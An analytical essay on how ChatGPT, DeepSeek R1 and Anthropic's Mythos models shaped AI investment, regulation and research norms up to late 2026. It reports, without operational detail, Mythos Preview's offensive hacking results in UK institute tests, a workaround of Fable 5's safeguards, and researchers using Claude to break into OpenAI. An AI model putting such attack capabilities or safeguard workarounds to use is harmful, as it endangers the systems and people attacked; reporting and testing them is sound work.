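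A delay of one or two years doesn't rule out ChatGPT as the cause, because data centres take time to build and the best chips were scarce in 2023. But the delay also makes other causes possible, especially the better models and growing sales of those two years.

### The case that the boom was coming anyway

Several companies were investing in large language models long before ChatGPT launched. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, introduced Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, in 2021. It began charging for Copilot in June 2022, so there was already evidence that people would pay for this kind of AI. In October 2022, Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, and Jasper, which sold marketing text written with OpenAI's models, each raised about $100 million.

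Without ChatGPT, the public would also have had access to a capable chatbot before long. Google had LaMDA, and Anthropic had finished training an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. The launch probably brought the boom forward by months rather than years.

Meta, however, had decided to buy more computers for AI before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022, five weeks before the launch, it told investors that it planned to invest $34–39 billion in 2023 and that AI would account for substantially all of the growth. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day, partly because of weak results and its expensive virtual-reality projects, and it ended up investing about $27 billion. In January 2025 Meta announced a plan to invest $60–65 billion that year, and its shares rose. Its managers may well have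 needed ChatGPT, and the products that followed, to persuade their shareholders. This resembles Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect, with shareholders in the place of taxpayers.

So the evidence that ChatGPT influenced investment is strong for share prices and generative AI start-up funding, but weaker for capital spending. Without the launch, there would probably still have been an AI boom by the middle of the decade, though perhaps with different companies in the lead.

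### DeepSeek and the first test of reversal

A demonstration in January 2025 had the opposite effect on investors. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the underlying model, not counting earlier research and experiments. If good models were that cheap, technology companies might need far fewer chips.

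On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Specialists had already had a week to read DeepSeek's paper and download its model. During that week DeepSeek's app reached the top of the American download charts, and investors could see that others had noticed too. The delay fits the idea that common knowledge can matter more than information, although some investors may have needed a week to work out what the paper implied.

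Among the companies that bought the chips, Microsoft and Meta stood by their spending plans over the next two weeks, and Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases. Their executives argued that cheaper AI would be used so much more that total demand for computing would rise. Nvidia's shares recovered most of their loss within a month, then fell again in April when the US government announced new tariffs. In June they passed their level from before the DeepSeek shock. The four companies spent about 65 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024.

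Investment held up easily after R1, but R1 wasn't a very hard test, because it gave people another reason to think AI would be useful even as it raised doubts about how many chips AI would need.

### The sell-off of late 2026

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 was a harder test because it began with doubts about whether the spending would ever pay off. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October and then lost about $8 trillion, more than 11 per cent of its value, in six weeks. Nvidia's shares dropped by 23 per cent in a single week even though its quarterly revenue had just passed $100 billion for the first time.

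Investors also feared that the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 5.5 per cent on 5 November as a result, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week later. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, its shares jumped by 33 per cent and the S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion.

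The recovery was fragile. AI shares were still rising on 1 December, but Nvidia lost another 7.8 per cent on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter. The response to its latest model had been muted, which shows that a new launch does not automatically renew investors' enthusiasm.

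Spending plans had barely changed by the end of October. Fitzgerald's total for 2026 slipped from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion, as Microsoft cut $5 billion because of delayed deliveries and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. The companies also indicated they would spend more in 2027. But they gave these forecasts before most of the sell-off, so it is too early to tell whether the sell-off will change what they build.

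### From expectations to obligations

The companies have much less freedom to change course than they had in 2023, because they and their customers have promised to pay for computing power years in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) cites the company's stock market listing filing, which shows $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. That is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Payments run until 2045, and $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic might therefore be able to avoid paying about a quarter of the total.

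EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in that time, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. It therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, or investors to cover the difference.

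Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the same date, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that hadn't started. Adding these totals to Anthropic's could count the same data centre twice, because a cloud company that promises capacity to a customer has to order chips and buildings to provide it.

Companies are also borrowing much more of the money they invest. Until recently, the largest cloud companies paid for most AI infrastructure themselves, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* But the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent in the year to September 2026, to $62 billion. The Bank now expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*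 (2026). It estimates their total debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion, but this includes leases and guarantees that may never cost them anything, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

A simple example shows why commitments like these make spending insensitive to small changes of mood. Suppose a company has to pay 10 a year for a data centre whether it uses it or not, and running the computers costs another 3. It signed the contract because it expected to earn 15 a year. If it now expects only 9, it will lose 4 a year, but it would lose 10 if it switched the computers off. So it carries on. It wouldn't sign a second contract unless it expected at least 13. Anywhere between 3 and 13, the company neither closes what it has nor adds to it, and its optimism can rise and fall a good deal without any visible effect. (This is the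 logic of sunk costs again, except that here most of the money is still to be paid.)

The same contract can make a reversal abrupt. A company that earns 9 and has to pay 13 needs lenders to provide the other 4 every year. As long as they do, nothing seems to be wrong. If they stop, the company can't cut its spending to 9, because 10 of the 13 is fixed. It has to renegotiate or default. The owner of the data centre then loses rent of 10 a year, and may have borrowed against that rent to build it. A small loss of confidence among lenders could therefore cause a large fall in spending, which could spread to companies whose own customers are doing well.

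The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns about this kind of chain, calling the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular arrangement, a company might finance a project, sell it equipment and buy its services, which makes it hard to tell who would bear the loss if demand fell short. The Bank also found that swings in AI share prices have so far had only limited effects on other markets. The largest cloud companies have other profitable businesses, so they are in a stronger position than the developers and data-centre operators that depend on them. The Bank reports that lenders have begun to charge more to lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

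AI hardware lasts about four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), so the chips that companies bought in the first rush after ChatGPT will need replacing around the end of the decade. The buildings and power connections last much longer. If some data centre owners go bankrupt before then, others could buy the sites cheaply and keep running them, so a financial reversal would probably wipe out much more of the investment than of the computing capacity it paid for.

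## Do demonstrations lead to laws and rules that last?

Many governments wrote new rules for AI after ChatGPT came out, and the US government reversed part of its AI policy after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The laws have lasted better than the executive orders, but officials had usually started work on those laws before the demonstration later credited with prompting them. The United States is the hardest test of whether rules last, because President Trump took office intending to undo his predecessor's AI policy. He revoked its central order on his first day in January 2025, then signed a milder order in June 2026 that restored part of it.

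### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. The scheme had no obvious place for a model like GPT-3, which customers could use for either purpose.

The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, worked on this gap during 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so the launch can't have influenced it much. Under the Council's text, a company whose general-purpose system might end up in a high-risk product would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements. The Commission would work out the details later. A company could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its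 instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

The European Parliament was still negotiating its own version of the AI Act when ChatGPT became famous. In June 2023 it voted to place duties on developers of what it called foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. They would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, have independent experts help assess the model, and register it in an EU database. Companies offering systems that generate text or images would also have to tell people that the output came from AI, guard against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

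Parliament's text therefore regulated the model itself, while the Council's rules depended on how a customer might use it. ChatGPT probably did much to cause this change, but it doesn't explain why the EU regulated general-purpose AI at all, since the Council had already agreed to do so.

The boom that followed ChatGPT also produced new opponents of regulation. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, was lobbying within months against strict rules for models like its own. That November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Under the December compromise, all developers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data, with partial exemptions for open-source models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce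 severe dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

These duties took effect in August 2025. Developers who break them can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission was due to gain the power to impose those fines on 2 August 2026, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Those requirements had been due in August 2026 and would move to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change the start date for the duties on general-purpose models, so the rules that ChatGPT helped to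 strengthen have held up better than the ones the Commission started with.

### Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster than the EU's legislators because it didn't need a new law. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Four weeks later it restored the service, after adding a fuller privacy notice, a way for people to object to their data being used in training, and an age check. The ban was meant to be temporary, but the authority kept the power to impose another.

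China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and final ones in July. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules require only that companies take effective measures to improve its accuracy, and they exempt systems that aren't offered to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The government has since added to these rules, and began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025.

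OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the regulator was mainly concerned with Chinese companies rushing to build their own versions. The government had decided to regulate this technology before ChatGPT came out. On 25 November 2022, five days before the launch, the regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis" that covered machine-written text. ChatGPT may explain why China wrote a second set of rules so soon after the first.

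### From Bletchley to Paris

The American response owed more to ChatGPT. Almost two years before the launch, Congress had told a federal agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in October 2022 the White House published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" that dealt mostly with discrimination and privacy. Neither paid much attention to the dangers of the largest models, but President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 did. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and hand over its safety test results, but not to get the government's approval for the model. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, and the AGORA database's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

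Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test these models.

This agreement on tone lasted little more than a year. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had been in force for less than 15 months. Three days later, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. In February, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes the AI adviser David Sacks complaining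 of a "doomer industrial complex".

ChatGPT had many more users during the Paris summit than during Bletchley, so a loss of interest in it can't explain the change in tone. An election explains it better. A demonstration may put a subject on every government's agenda, but voters still choose who sets policy on it.

The institutes survived under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their models. The new US government renegotiated these agreements to fit its priorities rather than dropping them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern among federal agencies, whose work often continued under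 a new name.

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

Outsiders could immediately check some of the evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. Anthropic described a 16-year-old flaw the model had found in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Developers had already fixed these flaws. But Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found still had no fix, so the public had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust.

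The UK's AI Security Institute had early access and ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

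The institute said the test couldn't establish whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the weakly defended test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He told Scientific American that the model was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said a large share of his colleagues had more or less expected it. Both pointed to the incentives that security companies and corporate security chiefs have to stress the worst case, and Martin noted that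 organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

Later tests removed one of these doubts. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. But the institute's figures for earlier models also support Swire's colleagues. In February, two months before the announcement, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate they would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above this trend, but anyone following it would have expected similar models soon.

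The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the whole episode was a marketing routine. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of a later Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. Marcus summed up the company's method as "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, and noted that several of the people behind "too dangerous to release" in 2019 had since moved to Anthropic. He was right that the company gained from the attention and that the wait was short. But a release with safeguards does not show that the unprotected model was harmless, and the British tests are good evidence that it could do harm.

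### Eight weeks to an executive order

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew the risks of Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said later that week that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders that Friday.

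The White House soon took a position on who should have access to Mythos Preview. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, officials objected on security grounds, according to Platformer. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and the government, but Anthropic denied this. Yet the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Some officials were therefore phasing out Anthropic's models while others tried to get Mythos Preview to more agencies.

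On 5 May CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model is capable of. Hassett raised the idea of a much stronger measure, a licence like the approval that new medicines need.

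The order that White House staff drafted was far weaker than that, but it still nearly failed. The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already on their way. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks, who had left his White House job, called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters he hadn't liked parts of the text.

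Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and fixing software flaws. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

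The main change from the May draft was the length of the review, which was cut from up to 90 days to 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition once the review was shortened.

CIO Dive called the order a "striking about-face", since Trump had revoked Biden's requirement to share test results on his first day in office. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the concerns about Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little, because the review is voluntary and most of the leading developers had already agreed to similar tests. The two judgements are compatible, because the first concerns what officials said and the second what companies had to do. Officials had stopped dismissing the danger, but Trump's order placed no requirements on the largest developers, whereas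 Biden's had required them to report to the government.

### The June restrictions

The government's strongest intervention came ten days later, outside the voluntary framework. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

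Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much it mattered. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

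Anthropic's version is more specific, and other researchers could check it by running the same prompts on publicly available models. But the company had just filed to list its shares, so it had a lot to lose. CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's summary of their view.

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to their safeguards. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration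 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Some observers thought that Anthropic had brought the restrictions on itself. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he said. Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, couldn't tell which it was. The order of 2 June did not settle the question, because its promise not to create a licensing system covered only the review process in the same section and did not limit the Commerce Department's older powers over exports.

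### Trump's reversal of tone and the talks with China

In September, three months after the order, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation. Trump went back to treating warnings about AI as a political attack, denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that, he said, only China was happy about. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also quotes Sacks, who told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they didn't, he would conclude that the warnings were another attempt to get regulation that suited them. Vance similarly said that if they thought they were building Frankenstein, they should stop.

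His government was also negotiating with China on the subject. Bessent was due to meet the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, shortly before Xi Jinping came to Washington for a state dinner. After the visit, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

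Before these talks, American and Chinese officials had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mythos Preview may have made a new round more urgent, since officials feared that China would soon have a similar model, but the hacking of OpenAI and other events of 2026 also gave them reasons to talk. An understanding that no one wrote down is also very easy to abandon.

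### Would Washington have changed course without Mythos?

In early May, two people familiar with White House discussions described a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of the AI systems that federal, state and local governments use. One of them said work on it had begun before Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. This is some evidence that policy was already changing, but it comes from one anonymous person, who may have wanted the administration to seem prepared. The framework was also narrower than the June order. Testing products it buys is an ordinary precaution for a government, whereas the order concerns models that developers plan to offer to others.

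The evidence for an earlier shift is better. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had been testing unreleased models for well over a year. In February, two months before anyone outside a small circle had heard of Mythos, the head of an AI safety lobby group told The New York Times that the political winds had "shifted in our direction". He had an interest in saying so, but he can't have been reacting to Mythos. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had also started by then, and had persuaded some officials they needed more control over AI companies.

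Mythos Preview may have brought the new policy forward by months rather than years. The strongest reason to think so is that OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.5 with similar hacking abilities soon after Anthropic's announcement, and showed it to selected companies and agencies in much the same way. If Anthropic had said nothing, officials would probably have faced the same problem before the summer.

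It is even less clear how much depended on the announcement being public. Anthropic had already been briefing American officials, and Bessent and Powell met the bankers the same day it was announced, so they must have learned enough to worry from those briefings or other private sources. Publicity probably mattered more to people nobody had briefed. Bank regulators in other countries now had a reason to call meetings, and critics of the AI industry had an example to cite. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the president's side urged him to make testing mandatory.

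The timing makes Mythos a likely cause of the June order, but the order's contents came mostly from agreements the government already had with developers. A voluntary review system might therefore have appeared in 2026 without any public demonstration, though probably later and with less argument.

### Mass use and announcement

The public learned what ChatGPT could do by using it. Teachers worried about homework, artists and publishers about copyright, and data protection authorities about personal information. Legislators could also try the product themselves, and the rules that followed in Europe and China covered a wide range of harms. By contrast, almost everyone who heard about Mythos Preview had to rely on a company's description of a single danger. So the June order defines the models it covers only by their cyber capabilities, although the officials behind it were also worried about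 biological weapons.

Because so few people could check Anthropic's claims, outside testers became much more important. Britain had set up its testing institute after ChatGPT, and two and a half years later it could give the public independent figures within days of the Mythos Preview announcement. The institute may be ChatGPT's most useful lasting effect on policy. Without it, the argument over Mythos Preview would have been even more like the one over GPT-2.

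Restrictions also meet more opposition once a model is in mass use. Keeping Mythos Preview from another 70 companies disappointed those companies and Anthropic, but few voters would have noticed. Withdrawing Fable 5 affected a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and the government backed down in less than three weeks. The Italian ban on ChatGPT ended almost as quickly. In both cases the company changed its product to satisfy the regulator, so neither government simply lost. But the episodes suggest that governments can limit access to a model much more easily before the public has it than afterwards.

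### What survived a hostile government

The table compares the measures by how a government can end them.

| Measure | What it takes to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | A new EU law | In force since August 2025 |
| Biden's 2023 order | The president's signature | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | A decision by the commerce secretary | Renamed, with new priorities |
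| Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Withdrawal by either side | Renegotiated |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | A decision by the Commerce Department | Lifted after 18 days |
| Trump's June 2026 order | The president's signature | No new president yet |

Only the American measures of 2023 and 2024 have faced a government that wanted to end them. The reporting requirement ended immediately, but the institute and its testing agreements survived. Their legal position was weak, because Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute and the agreements were voluntary. But by 2025 the institute had staff who knew how to test models, and companies found it useful to deal with one office in Washington. An agency with a skill that a new government needs has a good chance of surviving, even if that government dislikes its predecessor's reasons for creating it.

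A law can stay on the books while the government weakens the agency it created. The June order gives an important role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which exists by statute. According to the Brennan Center, the agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office.

A president can make or revoke an executive order with one signature, so an order is easy to reverse unless people come to depend on it. Repealing a federal law takes the House, the Senate and usually the president. If each of them has an even chance of wanting a certain rule gone, an order has a one-in-two chance of being revoked, while a law has a one-in-eight chance of repeal if the three decide independently. The real difference is often smaller because one party may control all three, but Senate procedure usually makes repeal harder. State laws are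 even better protected from a hostile president. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, but he could not do the same to California's 2025 law on frontier models. His officials did press Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their AI bills.

The same hurdles that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to pass. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stable AI policy in the United States has to come from Congress, and the Brennan Center lists steps Congress could take, including setting testing standards and funding an independent authority. As of June 2026, Congress had done neither. Anthropic also asked for binding rules, after an export directive that the government had not explained in detail left the company without its best products for 18 days.

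John Kingdon's idea of a policy window helps explain why orders and pledges are so common after a demonstration. The June order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, while the EU needed more than three years to get from its first proposal to a law in force, which is longer than any policy window stays open. ChatGPT could affect the AI Act because legislators were already halfway through writing it, and the Italian regulator and the US Commerce Department could act at once because older laws gave them the power. In the summer of 2026 Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so the alarm over Mythos led to an order that the next president can revoke.

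## What have demonstrations changed in research practice and in expectations about AI?

The clearest one-way change attributed to ChatGPT is in which problems researchers choose to study. Language researchers dropped whole lines of work and have shown little sign of returning to them. The leading laboratories explain much less about how they build their models than they did before ChatGPT's launch, but some competitors have become more open. Researchers' forecasts of AI progress have moved both ways. Americans became more worried about AI in 2023, and their worry then levelled off. Mathematicians, who saw AI solve some of their most famous problems in 2026, are adopting it quickly while they argue over the rules for using it.

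### What the laboratories stopped publishing

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, the sources of its training text, the training settings and the amount of computing used. It left all of these out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed little more about its method than that GPT-4 was a transformer, the type of neural network Google researchers had introduced in 2017, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback.

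OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's results than about its technical details. It published the model's scores on many school and professional exams, and a separate account of the dangers that testers had found. Other developers could therefore learn what such a model could do without learning how to build one. If Ben Cottier's findings on GPT-3 also apply here, this was the information the strongest competitors needed most, and withholding the technical details mainly slowed smaller groups.

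OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share so much in the past. A company has little to gain by admitting its motive is mostly commercial, so his statement is fairly good evidence that competition was the main reason.

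ChatGPT's influence is easier to see at Google. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff in February that the company would now publish papers only after it had turned the research into products. In an April 2022 paper, Google reported that its language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and described the training data and hardware in detail. In its May 2023 paper on the model's successor, PaLM 2, it withheld the size. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, formed by a merger of the company's two AI laboratories, was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

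The change also appears in publication counts. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 17,000 papers and found that industry's share fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less.

Google's rule makes more sense as a commercial measure than as a safety measure. Once a product is on sale, the public is already exposed to its dangers, so waiting until then mostly protects the company's lead. Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had become reluctant to publish results that made its own model, Gemini, look worse than its rivals. That reluctance is hard to justify on safety grounds.

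Some people did have safety reasons for secrecy. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites an interview in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. It also cites Anthropic's statement that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic's caution at that time was probably sincere, since in 2022 it had held back its chatbot Claude when a release could have won it an early lead. But its policy on papers would also have suited a company that only wanted to protect its methods.

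Both motives favour secrecy, so a company that loses one still has a reason not to publish. A company that publishes alone also gives its rivals its research and gets none of theirs in return. Some laboratories might return to openness if the others did. If so, the old norm still exists in Cristina Bicchieri's sense, even though the largest companies have stopped following it.

Other developers have disclosed more about their models. Meta published a long paper on its Llama 3 models in 2024 that gave their size and the amount of training data and computing used. DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1. The Allen Institute for AI began building a fully open family of models, OLMo, because ChatGPT had shown how far everyone else was behind OpenAI. A group led by Stanford researchers scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in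 May 2024, partly because companies gave the group information they had not published before. It fell to about 40 in late 2025, but the group had made its criteria stricter by then, which may explain some of the fall.

By 2026 AI companies kept their most advanced methods as trade secrets. In September security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI and, according to Hashim and colleagues, got access to many of its algorithmic secrets. Companies may also take a long time to explain the results they advertise. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult math competition problems, but according to Scientific American, the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

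### What language researchers gave up and took up

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. Many had spent years on separate systems for separate tasks. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work on sentiment classification, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative emotion. He said such questions had become peripheral and the entire field now concentrated on generating language.

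Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute said many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". Researchers are used to a competitor finishing a project before them, but R. Thomas McCoy of Yale said the same had happened to entire types of research with ChatGPT. A week after ChatGPT's launch, someone at a leading conference asked whether that conference would be the field's last. Doctoral students already working on their dissertations had to change direction, and some formed support groups.

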